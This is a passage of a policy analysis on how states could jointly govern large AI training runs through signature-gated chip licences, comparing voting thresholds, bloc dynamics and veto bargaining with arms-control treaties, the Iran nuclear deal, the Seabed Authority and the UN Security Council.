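Under a ratchet, the keyholders could not respond to new dangers by lowering a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, even if developers later needed only a tenth as much computation to train the same model. A ratchet also makes the threshold for loosening much more important, because the keyholders could never tighten a limit again after loosening it. If four of seven signatures were enough, four governments that were briefly in power at the same time could permanently remove a safeguard.

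### One signature to keep a chip running

The operating licence that Aarne and Petrie suggest would need a signature from only one major state. If there were seven such states, each could keep its own chips running, and the other six could not shut them down.

Letting any one state renew a licence removes most of the hostage problem, but it makes dangerous runs harder to halt. A developer with one friendly government could always renew its licence, even if the other six states thought its run was dangerous. The scheme can meet both aims only if it has separate licences for operating a chip and for using it in a large run. It might require one signature for ordinary work and six for a run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

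The one-signature rule would also make missing chips harder to deal with. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state that reports losing chips could rebuild trust by showing that nobody will renew the chips' licences. That would not reassure anyone if the same state could renew them by itself. The keyholders could list the missing chips and require more signatures for them, but each chip would have to detect that it was on the list, and its owner would try to prevent that.

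### A quorum to change the quorum

The schemes above all assume that the thresholds set by the founders stay fixed. Davidad thinks states should be able to change them, because a scheme could then begin with one or a few governments and admit others later without replacing the chips. He says the cryptography should therefore include "a quorum to change the quorum", meaning that changing a threshold would itself require a set number of signatures.

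A temporary majority could use this power to make its own decisions permanent. Suppose the threshold for changing either the ruleset or the thresholds is five signatures from seven keyholders. Five of them adopt a ruleset that favours their own developers, then raise this threshold to seven. Two years later, three of the five have new governments that want to repeal the ruleset, as do the two states that opposed it. These five could have repealed it under the old threshold, but now they also need the signatures of the two governments that still benefit from it.

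A simple safeguard is to require the larger of the old and new thresholds for any change to the threshold. Raising it from five to seven would then take seven signatures, so five states could not entrench their ruleset without the consent of the other two. Lowering it from seven to five would also take seven, so a majority could not remove each state's veto. The same requirement would have to cover permanent limits on future rules, because five states could otherwise use those limits to entrench their ruleset.

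The threshold for changing the approval rule would also have to apply to admitting new members. If five keyholders admitted two allies and left the number of signatures at five, the rule would change from 5-of-7 to 5-of-9. Authorizing a run would still take five signatures, but blocking one would take five keyholders instead of three, so the two original keyholders who opposed them would lose much of their influence.

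None of this helps against a mistake that all seven governments agree on, and their successors would also have to agree unanimously to correct it. Thresholds that expired after ten years would give later governments another chance, but those governments would have to repeat the hardest part of the negotiation, and the founders would again have to decide what would happen if the new talks failed.

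The nuclear test-ban treaty makes minor changes easier to pass than important ones. According to the CTBTO, an amendment needs support from a majority of the member states and no votes against, so one state can block it by voting no but not by staying away. Technical and administrative changes, such as those to the list of monitoring stations, pass if the Executive Council recommends them and no state objects within 90 days. If a state does object, the change goes to a conference of all members, where two-thirds of those present and voting can approve it if they fail to reach consensus. A similar procedure for chips would let one state delay a routine bug fix but not prevent it.

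### Two rules for inspecting a suspect

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty both let a state demand an inspection of another state that it suspects of cheating, but they have opposite defaults. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless the executive council votes to stop it, while the test-ban treaty requires the council's approval first.

Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members vote to stop it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes.

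Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it, and the council must decide within 96 hours of the request.

Suppose that about a third of each council supports an inspection, a third opposes it and a third abstains to avoid offending anyone. The chemical weapons inspection would go ahead, because its opponents would have only about 14 of the 31 votes needed to block it. The nuclear inspection would not, because its supporters would have only 17 of the 30 votes needed to approve it.

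Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote under either treaty, which widens the difference. If both sit on the council, nine of the other 39 members can ensure that a chemical weapons inspection goes ahead by not voting against it. On the test-ban council, 20 of the other 49 can block a nuclear inspection by not voting for it.

The test-ban treaty also changes the threshold and default as an inspection proceeds:

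| Decision | Votes required | If the council does not reach that number |
|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | 30 in favour | No inspection |
| Stop it after the inspectors' first report | 26 in favour | It continues |
| Drill for evidence | 26 in favour | No drilling |
| Extend it by up to 70 days | 26 in favour | It ends after 60 days |
| Keep it going after the inspectors recommend ending it | 34 in favour | It ends |

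Once an inspection has begun, it continues unless a majority votes to stop it early, but drilling or extra time requires a majority in favor. The inspectors can also recommend ending the inspection, and it ends unless two-thirds of the council object. An AI scheme could work similarly, setting a high threshold to start a training run, letting it continue by default for a fixed period, and requiring another vote before it grows larger than planned.

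Chips could not copy every part of this. A chip cannot safely be set to keep running unless a majority objects, because its owner could block the objections. The keyholders could instead license the whole fixed period in advance, but then they could not halt the run early. Or they could give a joint secretariat a key and instruct it to renew the licence every week unless a majority objected. They would then have to trust the secretariat, which the chips were meant to make unnecessary.

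Neither inspection rule has ever been used. No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and July 2025, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from OPCW, the organization that carries out the convention. States have asked OPCW for other kinds of missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain.

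States have had occasions to use the rule. In April 2018 the United States and its allies fired missiles at sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) repeats the arms-control specialist Paul Walker's question of why the United States did not ask for a challenge inspection if it knew enough about these sites to attack them.

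The lack of requests might mean that the threat of an inspection deters cheating, or that states dislike making a formal accusation that might prove wrong. The record does not show which explanation is right, but it does show that a low threshold is no use unless a state is willing to act. OPCW (2025) notes that its secretariat cannot start an investigation until a state asks for one.

Halting a training run could be politically easier because a keyholder would not have to accuse anybody. It could fail to renew the licence and blame a slow internal review. But that would also make it easier for states to halt runs for bad reasons. Both inspection treaties discourage abuse by letting the council consider charging the accuser for an unfounded inspection, and the test-ban council can also suspend the accuser's right to request more inspections. It would be much harder to penalize a government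 for not renewing a licence.

The test-ban rule has never been used, because the treaty has not entered into force. Every state listed in one of the treaty's annexes must ratify it first, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it. The negotiators set different thresholds for starting, continuing, extending and ending an inspection, but none of these can take effect without unanimous ratification by the listed states.

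## Whether a threshold can stop allied blocs from approving their own runs

Some keyholders would be allies, but most of the thresholds discussed so far are based on the assumption that each keyholder judges a training run separately. A bloc that always signs together acts like one keyholder with several keys. If it has enough keys to meet the threshold, it can approve its own members' runs without asking its rivals, so the scheme restrains only the rivals.

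Aarne and Petrie see a similar problem within a single state. A state with several votes could divide them among independent representatives who were free to disagree, but Aarne and Petrie expect the state would make its representatives vote together.

### What one bloc can do alone

Suppose a bloc holds b of the n keys and its members always act together. It cannot approve a run alone if b is less than the threshold m. It cannot block one alone if the other keyholders can reach the threshold without it, which requires n − b to be at least m. To deny the bloc both powers, m must satisfy

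b < m ≤ n − b

A whole-number threshold fits between these limits only if b is less than half of n, in which case there are n − 2b suitable thresholds. With nine keys, a bloc of two leaves five suitable thresholds, a bloc of three leaves three, a bloc of four leaves one (five signatures), and a bloc of five leaves none.

If two blocs hold all the keys between them, at least one has half or more, so it can either approve or block a run alone. Any threshold high enough to stop the larger bloc from approving its own runs also gives the smaller bloc a veto. For example, if the blocs have five and four keys, the larger one can approve alone under any threshold up to five. At six or above, it needs a signature from the smaller bloc, which can block the run by refusing.

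Weighted votes or a more complicated formula would not help. Suppose every member of one bloc signs for a run and every member of the other refuses. If the chips start the run, the first bloc can approve runs alone, and if they don't, the second bloc can block runs alone. A rule can avoid both results only if some keyholders belong to neither bloc.

A supermajority rule that gives no single state a veto may still give one to a bloc. If all the keyholders are allies, even a unanimity rule doesn't let their rivals block a run. The five states that Belfield considers essential to a Secure Chips Agreement are all allies, so China would have no say however many of them had to approve a run.

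### Four allies, three rivals and two neutrals

Neutral keyholders allow more arrangements. In one invented example, the nine keyholders are a bloc of four, a rival bloc of three, and two neutral states.

| Signatures required | Refusals needed to block | Bloc of four, alone | Bloc of three, alone | Who can authorize a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | Can approve | Can do neither | The larger bloc, or the smaller bloc and one neutral |
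| 5 | 5 | Can do neither | Can do neither | The larger bloc and one neutral, or the smaller bloc and both neutrals |
| 6 | 4 | Can block | Can do neither | The larger bloc and both neutrals, or members of both blocs |
| 7 | 3 | Can block | Can block | Only groups with members of both blocs |
| 8 | 2 | Can block | Can block | Both blocs and at least one neutral, or all but one member of the blocs and both neutrals |
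| 9 | 1 | Can block | Can block | All nine |

With a threshold of four, the larger bloc can approve any run on its own. The other five keyholders also have enough signatures to authorize runs, so the two groups could each license their own developers. If the same threshold applied to rulesets, they could sign contradictory ones. Any threshold above half the keyholders prevents this, because two groups of that size must share at least one member.

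With a threshold of five, neither bloc can approve or block a run alone, so the neutral states decide any dispute between them. Even if the neutral states are impartial, the larger bloc has an advantage because it needs only one neutral signature, while the smaller bloc needs two. If each neutral state independently agrees to half of all requests, the larger bloc can get 75% of its runs approved without its rivals' support, and the smaller bloc can get 25%. Both blocs would also have a reason to offer the neutral states something in return for their signatures.

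Raising the threshold to six helps mainly the larger bloc, although it looks like a compromise. The larger bloc gains a veto and can still approve a run if both neutral states agree. The smaller bloc cannot block a run alone, and it now needs at least one signature from the larger bloc to approve one.

Seven is the lowest threshold that guarantees that both blocs have consented. The larger bloc and the neutral states have six keys together, so they need at least one from the smaller bloc. The smaller bloc and the neutral states have five, so they need at least two from the larger. The two blocs have seven keys between them, so the neutral states have no influence when the blocs agree. At a threshold of eight, the two neutral states could block a run by refusing together, and at nine either of them could block it alone.

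Aarne and Petrie's formula for the number of votes needed to block a run is one vote too low, which could mislead the smaller bloc. Under a 6-of-9 rule, the formula gives three, so a bloc with three votes might sign the treaty believing it had a veto. But if three keyholders refuse, the other six can still approve the run.

### When keyholders change sides

These results depend on how many keys each bloc has, and alliances can change while a treaty is in force. Under the 5-of-9 rule, if just one neutral state permanently joined the larger bloc, that bloc would have five keys and could approve its own runs.

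A threshold of five depends on the neutral states staying neutral. The 7-of-9 rule is more robust in this respect, because even if both neutral states joined the larger bloc, that bloc would have six keys and would still need one from the smaller bloc. But the 7-of-9 rule depends on the smaller bloc staying together. If one of its three members became neutral, the larger bloc and the neutral states would have seven keys between them, and the two remaining members could not block a run.

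Giving each bloc a single key would remove some of the incentive to recruit allies, because a new ally would bring no extra key. If the two blocs held one key each and the neutral states held a third, a 2-of-3 rule would work much like the 5-of-9 rule. The most powerful member of each bloc would probably control the bloc's key, so an AI power might like this arrangement better than its smaller allies would.

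### Five of eight votes on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a voting rule that one group of allies could satisfy alone. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. A Joint Commission supervised the agreement, and the seven states and the European Union's foreign policy chief each had one vote on it. According to EEAS's *Annex IV*, the part of the agreement that governs the commission, it normally decided by consensus, but five votes in favour were enough to settle a dispute over inspectors' access to a suspect site, and no quorum was required.

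*Verification Under the Iran Deal*, from the American advocacy group NIAC, pointed out that the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU would have a five-to-three majority if they voted as a bloc. Approving an inspection took five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not protect a site unless one of the other five broke with the bloc. If the threshold had been six, those three could have blocked every request.

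The rule was part of a procedure with a strict timetable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carried out the inspections, could ask to visit an undeclared site if Iran's explanations did not satisfy it. The two sides had 14 days to reach an arrangement, the commission had seven more to decide, and Iran then had three to comply, a total of 24 days according to Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*. The agreement also described the commission's power cautiously. Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted that the members would "advise" on the means by which Iran had to respond. Whatever they advised, Iran still had to let the inspectors in, whereas a chip would act on valid signatures by itself.

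The commission used different rules for inspecting Iran and for permitting its nuclear activities. Iran needed consensus to test prototypes of new centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so the United States could block a test even if everyone else agreed. Similar rules for AI would let a bloc demand an inspection of a rival's data centre, but the bloc would need that rival's consent to approve a large training run.

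Some proposals passed despite the need for consensus. States that wanted to sell Iran nuclear equipment had to send their proposals to a working group of the commission, in which the EU coordinated but did not vote. The group recommended a proposal if nobody objected within 30 working days. If somebody did, any two members could refer it to the full commission, which could approve it only by consensus. The UN Security Council made the final decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, the council had received 37 nuclear-related proposals by December 2017 and had approved 24 and rejected three. Rivals with vetoes could evidently approve routine requests, though none of these mattered as much as a frontier training run would.

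There appears to be no public record of a vote under the five-vote rule. This is weak evidence that nobody used it, because the commission's work was confidential. Its members also could not start the process themselves. Only the IAEA could, as INSS, an Israeli security institute, observed.

At least one serious dispute over access was handled outside the Joint Commission. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Presses Iran* reports that by June 2020 Iran had refused for about a year to let inspectors visit two locations. The IAEA's board of governors passed a resolution calling on Iran to cooperate. On 26 August, Iran and the IAEA announced in a joint statement, published by USIP (the United States Institute of Peace), that Iran would provide access. The pressure came from the board and direct negotiations, with no reported vote in the Joint Commission.

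By then the Western members could no longer have won such a vote alone. The United States had left the deal in May 2018, but the text still required five votes in favour. Britain, France, Germany and the EU had four, so they needed one more from Iran, Russia or China. Those three could now together block access, although they had gained no votes.

The same thing could happen with chips if a keyholder left and the others did not lower the threshold. If the larger bloc in the nine-key example lost a member under the 5-of-9 rule, its remaining three members would need the approval of both neutral states for a run, as their rivals already did.

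### How reliably allies vote together

In the disputes over Iran, too, the same allies voted together on one question and split on another. The IAEA board passed a resolution on 19 June 2020 by 25 votes to 2, with seven abstentions. France, Germany and Britain had introduced it, and the American representative said the United States supported it, according to PBS. RFE/RL's *U.S. Iran Envoy Calls IAEA Resolution 'Significant'* (2020) reports that Russia and China cast the two votes against.

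Two months later the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran through a mechanism in the deal it had left. This time its European allies opposed it. Tasnim's *Iran*, a report by an Iranian news agency, said that Iran's deputy foreign minister had announced after a meeting of the Joint Commission that Britain, France and Germany had joined Iran, Russia and China in rejecting the American claim. Iran had an interest in presenting its opponents as divided, but the American attempt did fail. AFP's *Iran allows UN access to alleged nuclear sites* (2020) reported that the UN had blocked it hours before Iran agreed to admit the inspectors.

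The division ended in August 2025, when Britain, France and Germany used the same mechanism themselves. The sanctions then returned, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), the deal is effectively no longer in force. In 2020 the Western allies had agreed that Iran should admit inspectors but disagreed about whether the United States could still restore sanctions, so their agreement on inspections was a poor guide to their positions on sanctions.

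A few votes on one country's nuclear programme cannot show how often allies would agree about AI. Some allies also avoid commitments to vote together. According to Forethought, Britain negotiated the freedom of European members to vote separately in Intelsat, where the United States and its other partners could eventually outvote a united Europe on some decisions. Allies might be similarly divided over a training run if they expected one of them to keep most of the benefits.

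Even a small chance of disagreement matters when a bloc has no votes to spare. Suppose each member follows the bloc's position 90% of the time, independently of the others. A bloc of five that needs five votes succeeds only 59% of the time. With a sixth member, it can lose one vote and still win, so its chance rises to 89%. Real allies influence each other, so their decisions would not be independent, but a spare vote would still protect the bloc from a single dissenter.

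This makes it risky to assume that a threshold just above the larger bloc's size will restrain it. It is equally risky for the smaller bloc to rely on a veto that works only if all its members refuse. In the nine-key example with a threshold of seven, each of the three smaller allies could be pressured to sign for a rival's run. If each gives way 10% of the time, at least one will do so 27% of the time. The larger bloc could then approve the run if both neutral states also signed.

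### Requiring approval from each side

A concurrent majority addresses this weakness by counting each group's votes separately. For example, the nine keyholders could require signatures from three of the four members of the larger bloc and two of the three members of the smaller one. A single member that gave way to pressure could then no longer provide its bloc's consent. If each member again has a 10% chance of giving way, the chance that at least two of the smaller bloc's three members do so is less than 3%.

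This rule also makes some approvals easier, because a run could start with five signatures instead of seven. One dissenter from each bloc and one neutral state could together prevent a run under the 7-of-9 rule, but not under the concurrent majority, because each bloc would still have enough members in favour. The neutral states would have no influence unless the rule also required one of their signatures.

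The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, has used concurrent majorities since 1994. Its council has 36 members with one vote each. Four seats go to major consumers of the minerals found on the seabed, four to the states that have invested most in seabed mining, and four to major exporters of those minerals. Each of these groups forms a "chamber" for voting, and the developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth.

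UNCLOS Debate, a website about the UN law of the sea convention, traces the idea to a 1970 proposal by the Nixon administration. Its purpose was to protect minority interests while keeping majority rule and one vote per country.

The council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, most important decisions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and they fail if a majority in any chamber is opposed, according to the treaty text in ChanRobles Virtual Law Library. A tie does not block a decision, so opponents in a four-member chamber need three votes. (Forethought's summary table describes the rule as requiring a majority in every chamber, which is slightly too strict.)

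The chambers make it much easier for small groups to block a proposal. If all 36 members vote, a proposal needs 24 votes, so it normally takes 13 to defeat it. But three large investors can use their chamber to defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support. The fourth chamber adds much less blocking power. If it had 24 members, opponents would need 13 votes to control it, and 13 votes would already defeat the proposal in the full council.

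A seat in a shared chamber still does not give a state its own veto. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* makes this objection on behalf of American critics of the convention. In a four-member chamber, the United States could block a decision only with the votes of two other members. Forethought attributes the United States' failure to join the authority to the lack of weighted voting. An AI power that distrusted its allies might similarly demand a chamber to itself, which would amount to an individual veto.

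The authority defines three of its chambers by what states buy, invest in or export. Similar chambers would be a poor way to protect rivals in AI. Suppose chip producers formed one chamber and states with frontier AI developers formed another. The United States and its allies could have a majority in both, which would let them approve their own runs over China's objection. To guarantee that both sides consented, the chambers would have to be defined by which side each state is on.

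Political blocs have been part of voting rules before. Forethought describes UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body founded in 1964, as the first organization to formalize them. UNCTAD created a procedure for blocs to reconcile their positions before a vote but never used it, because the blocs reached agreement informally. With AI chips, though, designers would have to write each keyholder's bloc into the rules. A state that changed sides would still count as a member of its old bloc until the keyholders signed an amendment, and its new allies might refuse to sign.

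The Council of the European Union uses another kind of double requirement. Many of its laws need support from 55% of the members, representing 65% of the population. To stop the three largest members from vetoing laws by themselves, a proposal that falls short on population can still pass unless at least four members oppose it. AI keyholders could similarly let opponents stop a run only if those opponents came from more than one bloc. But if there were only two blocs, this would again let the larger one approve its own runs, because one bloc has to win whenever the two disagree completely.

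### How chips could check for both blocs

A chip could enforce a concurrent majority with ordinary signatures. The counting program that Petrie and Aarne describe would need a group label beside each public key and a separate count for each group. It would accept a licence only when every count reached its group's threshold. This would require no new cryptography, and everyone could see which states had signed.

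Secret sharing can enforce the same rule by dividing the secret twice. In the earlier example, the secret was 7 and the scheme used arithmetic modulo 11. The person who sets up the scheme could pick a random number for the larger bloc, such as 10, and assign 8 to the smaller bloc, because 10 + 8 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Shamir's method would then split the 10 so that any three of the larger bloc's four members could recover it, and the 8 so that any two of the smaller bloc's three members could. If all the members of the larger bloc pooled their shares, they would learn only the number 10, which is compatible with every possible secret. Cryptographers call this a compartmented scheme.

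Each bloc could instead have its own threshold signature, so nobody would ever hold the complete key. The chip would store one public key for each bloc and require a signature from both. This would also hide disagreements within a bloc, which allies might appreciate.

If each bloc used a single joint signature, the chip could check only that the bloc had signed, not that enough of its members had agreed. A bloc could give all its shares of the signing key to its most powerful member without telling its rivals. Separate signatures from each state are better if the agreement is meant to protect the smaller allies as well as the rival bloc, although a chip cannot verify that a state signed freely.

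Requiring signatures from both blocs would still do little if one bloc had built a backdoor into the device that checks the signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each chip could have two guarantee processors with the same specification, one designed and made by each bloc. Everything would pass through both processors, and the chip would lock down if their outputs did not match. They think this would work best if there were only two blocs and the members of each trusted one another. Other countries could also trust the chips if they believed the blocs would not collude.

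The blocs would still need to trust whatever compared the two outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each built by a different bloc. They think the extra cost could be tolerable if it raised the security overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

If either bloc hid a flaw in its own processor, it could not use the flaw to approve a forbidden run, because the other processor would disagree. But it might be able to secretly make the outputs differ, which would lock its rival's chips and stop the rival's runs.

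## Whether states use vetoes to extract concessions

When a scheme makes one keyholder's signature essential, that keyholder can ask for something in return, which economists call hold-up. The keyholder might want money, access to the finished model, or an end to sanctions unrelated to AI.

Suppose a training run is worth 90 units to the applicant and would do 10 units of harm to each of three keyholders, perhaps by helping a rival's army. The benefit exceeds the total harm, so some deal could leave everyone better off. Under unanimity, no keyholder will sign for less than 10, but each can ask for much more because the applicant needs all three signatures. If each holds out for 40, the total is 120, which is more than the run is worth to the applicant, so it doesn't happen.

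Under a 2-of-3 rule, the applicant can drop whichever keyholder asks for the most. Each keyholder knows that if the other two sign, it will suffer the harm and receive nothing, so it may accept as little as 1 unit. The applicant could then get its licence by giving two keyholders 1 unit each, for a run that does 30 units of harm. It could do this even if the run were worth only 25 units, less than the harm it does.

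The competition that prevents hold-up can also leave keyholders without fair compensation. If a run would cause a keyholder a loss of 10 units, a demand for 10 would only cover that loss, while a demand for 40 would include 30 units beyond it. Outsiders would struggle to tell compensation from extraction, because only the keyholder knows how much the run would hurt it.

### Bargaining over a shrinking sum

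The standard model of this kind of bargaining comes from David Baron and John Ferejohn (1989). A group has a sum to divide, and a randomly chosen member proposes a division. If enough members accept, the game ends. If not, the sum shrinks to a fraction δ of its size, and the group repeats the process with a new random draw of the proposer.

With three members, anyone who refuses an offer will get on average a third of the smaller sum, or δ/3, so a proposer has to offer that much to each other member whose vote it needs. If δ = 0.9, that is 30% of the original sum. A proposer who needs two votes, including its own, gives 30% to one other member and keeps 70%. Under unanimity, it gives 30% to each of the other two and keeps 40%.

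With n members and a threshold of m, each vote costs δ/n and the proposer keeps 1 − (m − 1)δ/n. For nine keyholders and δ = 0.9, this gives:

| Signatures required | Keyholders the proposer pays | Share for each | Share the proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 10% | 60% |
| 7 of 9 | 6 | 10% | 40% |
| 9 of 9 | 8 | 10% | 20% |

Everyone is equally likely to propose, so the average share is one ninth under any of these rules. Real keyholders would not propose equally often. A state whose developers often applied for licences would usually be the one making concessions, so it would want a low threshold. A state whose developers never applied would prefer a high threshold, since it could then expect to be offered concessions for its signature more often.

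The model also predicts that the first proposal always passes, even under unanimity, because everyone can work out what the others will accept. In theory, a veto therefore changes who gets the money without wasting any.

A veto is worth most to a state that is the only one to have it. In *Voting and Vetoing* (1996), the economist Eyal Winter studied committees in which some members have vetoes and others do not. He found that the members with vetoes take nearly everything when delay costs little. The three-member game shows why. Suppose a proposal needs two votes and one of them must come from a particular member. The other two compete to be the second vote, but nobody can replace the veto holder, whose average share works out at

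(2 − δ) / (6 − 5δ)

With δ = 0.9, the veto holder gets 73% on average and the others about 13% each. With δ = 0.99, it gets 96%. If δ = 0, so that one refusal ends the bargaining, it gets a third, the same as everyone else. A veto is therefore valuable because the applicant can come back with a better offer. Winter considered deadlines as one way to weaken veto holders. An AI scheme could similarly make a refused developer wait a year before applying again, but the keyholders would have to stick to that rule even if a better offer was available the next day.

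### What people do in the laboratory

People in experiments reject more offers than the theory predicts, especially under unanimity. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg had 48 Oxford students play a bargaining game fifteen times with changing partners. Groups of three divided £20, which shrank by 10% after each failed round. When two votes were enough, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% when all three had to agree.

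In a second experiment, Miller and Vanberg (2014, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*) had 101 students bargain in groups of three or seven over a sum that halved each time they failed to agree.

| Group | Loss from each failed round | Passed under majority rule | Passed under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 10% | 87% | 70% |
| Three people | 50% | 88% | 74% |
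| Seven people | 50% | 75% | 67% |

Buchanan and Tullock had expected the disadvantage of unanimity to grow faster in larger groups. But the gap between the two rules was smaller in groups of seven, at 8 percentage points instead of 14. The statistical evidence from this second experiment is fairly weak, because it had only eight sessions and people in the same session influence each other.

Unanimity inevitably causes some extra failures because more people have to agree. But Miller and Vanberg also found that individuals refused low offers more often. People refused offers of about 30% of the sum, the least that theory says they should accept, 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% of the time under majority rule. They accepted generous offers equally often under both rules. Miller and Vanberg suggest this is because someone who refuses under majority rule risks getting nothing in the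 next round, while under unanimity nobody can be left out.

Holding out earned these students very little. In the 22 cases where someone's refusal under unanimity led to another round, the average rejected offer was 28% and the next offer was 32%. But the group lost a tenth of the original sum by going to another round, so the new offer was worth 28.8% of that sum, less than one percentage point more than the offer refused.

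Unanimity protected people from being shut out. Under majority rule, more than three-quarters of proposals in the last ten games gave one person nothing, while under unanimity almost every proposal gave everyone at least 30%.

Students who cannot talk to each other are poor stand-ins for diplomats. *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2018) reports an experiment in which 155 students in Los Angeles bargained in groups of five under unanimity, with the sum shrinking by a fifth after each failure to agree. Without communication, 44% of groups did not agree in the first round, and groups lost about 15% of the money. When members could message each other before each proposal, fewer than 7% of groups were delayed, and groups kept 99% of the money. More than 90% of agreements were exactly equal splits.

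Talking helped partly because it carried no penalty and an equal split was an obvious answer. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* (Merkel and Vanberg, 2020), every second of talk increased the chance that the game would end without a deal, and groups talked for longer under unanimity. Keyholders with different armies, economies and fears about AI would also have no obvious equal split to agree on, since it would not be clear what an equal share of a training run was.

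Unanimity can also be better when a group ought to wait. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024) gave groups of three people $24 to divide. If a group delayed, it had a 20% chance of losing everything. Otherwise, the sum in the next round was equally likely to be $24 or $96. Waiting paid well on average, but under majority rule some groups took the $24 immediately. Groups earned an average of $56.25 under unanimity and $47.13 under majority rule. In two other versions, where waiting was worth less or nothing, earnings did not differ significantly between the two rules.

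People have more reason to take a small share now if others could exclude them from a larger one later. Similarly, a group of states might approve a risky AI training run because each fears that the others will approve a rival's run next month. If approval had to be unanimous, they could wait for better safety methods without that fear, at least for runs covered by the scheme.

### The veto at the Security Council

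The UN Security Council is the best-known body in which some members have vetoes and others don't. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States sit on it permanently, and the General Assembly elects ten other members for two-year terms. Except on procedural questions, a decision needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member against.

Any member of the council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, could block action. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) explains that the UN's founders blamed this rule for gridlock and limited the veto to the most powerful states. Many smaller states objected at the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945. The American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy. The smaller states accepted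 the veto because there would have been no UN without it.

The council has long allowed decisions to pass when a permanent member abstains, although the Charter seems to require all five to vote in favour. A permanent member that stays away does not block a decision either. The council was able to recommend military help for South Korea in June 1950 because the Soviet Union was boycotting it. In 2011 Russia and China abstained on the resolution that authorized force in Libya, and it passed with ten votes.

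Under a rule that required signatures from all five, neither resolution would have passed. A chip only counts signatures, so an abstention would have the same effect as a refusal. A government that can accept a decision but doesn't want to endorse it at home would lose a useful option. Designers could partly restore that option by letting keyholders sign an abstention. A chip might then require nine signatures in favour, plus a signature of either kind from each major state. A major state that signed neither would still block the run.

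*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026, which blocked 265 proposals. (It leaves out two that permanent members cast in private meetings.)

| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Vetoes since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| Britain | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

At least three more followed in 2026. In September, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel that monitored sanctions on Iran, and in October Russia vetoed an American resolution on Western Sahara.

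### Vetoes that protect an ally

Most recent vetoes look like attempts to protect the vetoing state or a friendly government. According to Security Council Report, the United States has used its veto most often to block decisions it considered harmful to Israel. Russia has vetoed eighteen draft resolutions on Syria since 2011, and China joined it on ten of them. Britain, France and the United States, which had strong economic ties with South Africa, together vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981.

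These states wanted the proposal to fail and did not seem to be seeking concessions. It is hard to imagine what Russia would have accepted in return for abandoning the Syrian government. The AI equivalent would be a state that refuses to approve a rival's training run because it fears the result.

States can also use the threat of a veto to change a proposal. In April 2026 the council considered a resolution on the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route that a war had largely closed. Interfax (2026) reported that an early version would have authorized force, but that its drafters removed that provision for fear of a Russian or Chinese veto. Russia and China vetoed the weaker version anyway, although eleven members voted for it, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026). The drafters' concession was on the subject of the resolution itself, like an extra safety test that a keyholder might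 ask for before signing.

A veto can produce a result that neither side proposed. The American draft on Western Sahara would have backed Moroccan sovereignty and ended the UN peacekeeping mission there in April 2027. After vetoing it, Russia proposed extending the mission for a year, but only three members voted in favour, with one against and eleven abstaining. The mission's mandate was due to expire the next day (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). Keyholders could likewise fail to agree on a successor to a ruleset that is about to expire.

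### Vetoes that states traded

The clearest bargains at the Security Council concerned new members. Sixty of the 320 vetoes blocked applications to join the UN, and the Soviet Union cast 51 of those. (Security Council Report gives a lower figure, 37.) The Soviet Union feared a pro-Western majority in the General Assembly, but it also used these vetoes to bargain, offering to let in states such as Italy if Western states let in its allies. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that a member could not make its vote for one applicant depend on the admission of others. The bargaining continued, and in December 1955 sixteen states joined the UN in a package deal.

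The Republic of China (Taiwan), which then held China's UN seat, vetoed Mongolia's application to join. The Soviet Union later refused to let Mauritania in unless Mongolia could join too. The United States pressed Taiwan to give way, and Mongolia and Mauritania both joined in October 1961. Mauritania had to wait because of a dispute in Asia in which it had no part. A state with a veto over AI training runs could likewise block one developer's licence until a developer in another country received one.

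China used its veto similarly in January 1997, when it blocked a plan to send 155 military observers to Guatemala, which had diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Nobody suggested that the observers would threaten China. Ten days later, after talks in which Guatemala reportedly agreed to stop supporting Taiwan's campaign for a UN seat, China let the mission go ahead. A ten-day delay would do little harm to an AI developer, but the concessions needed to end it might do more.

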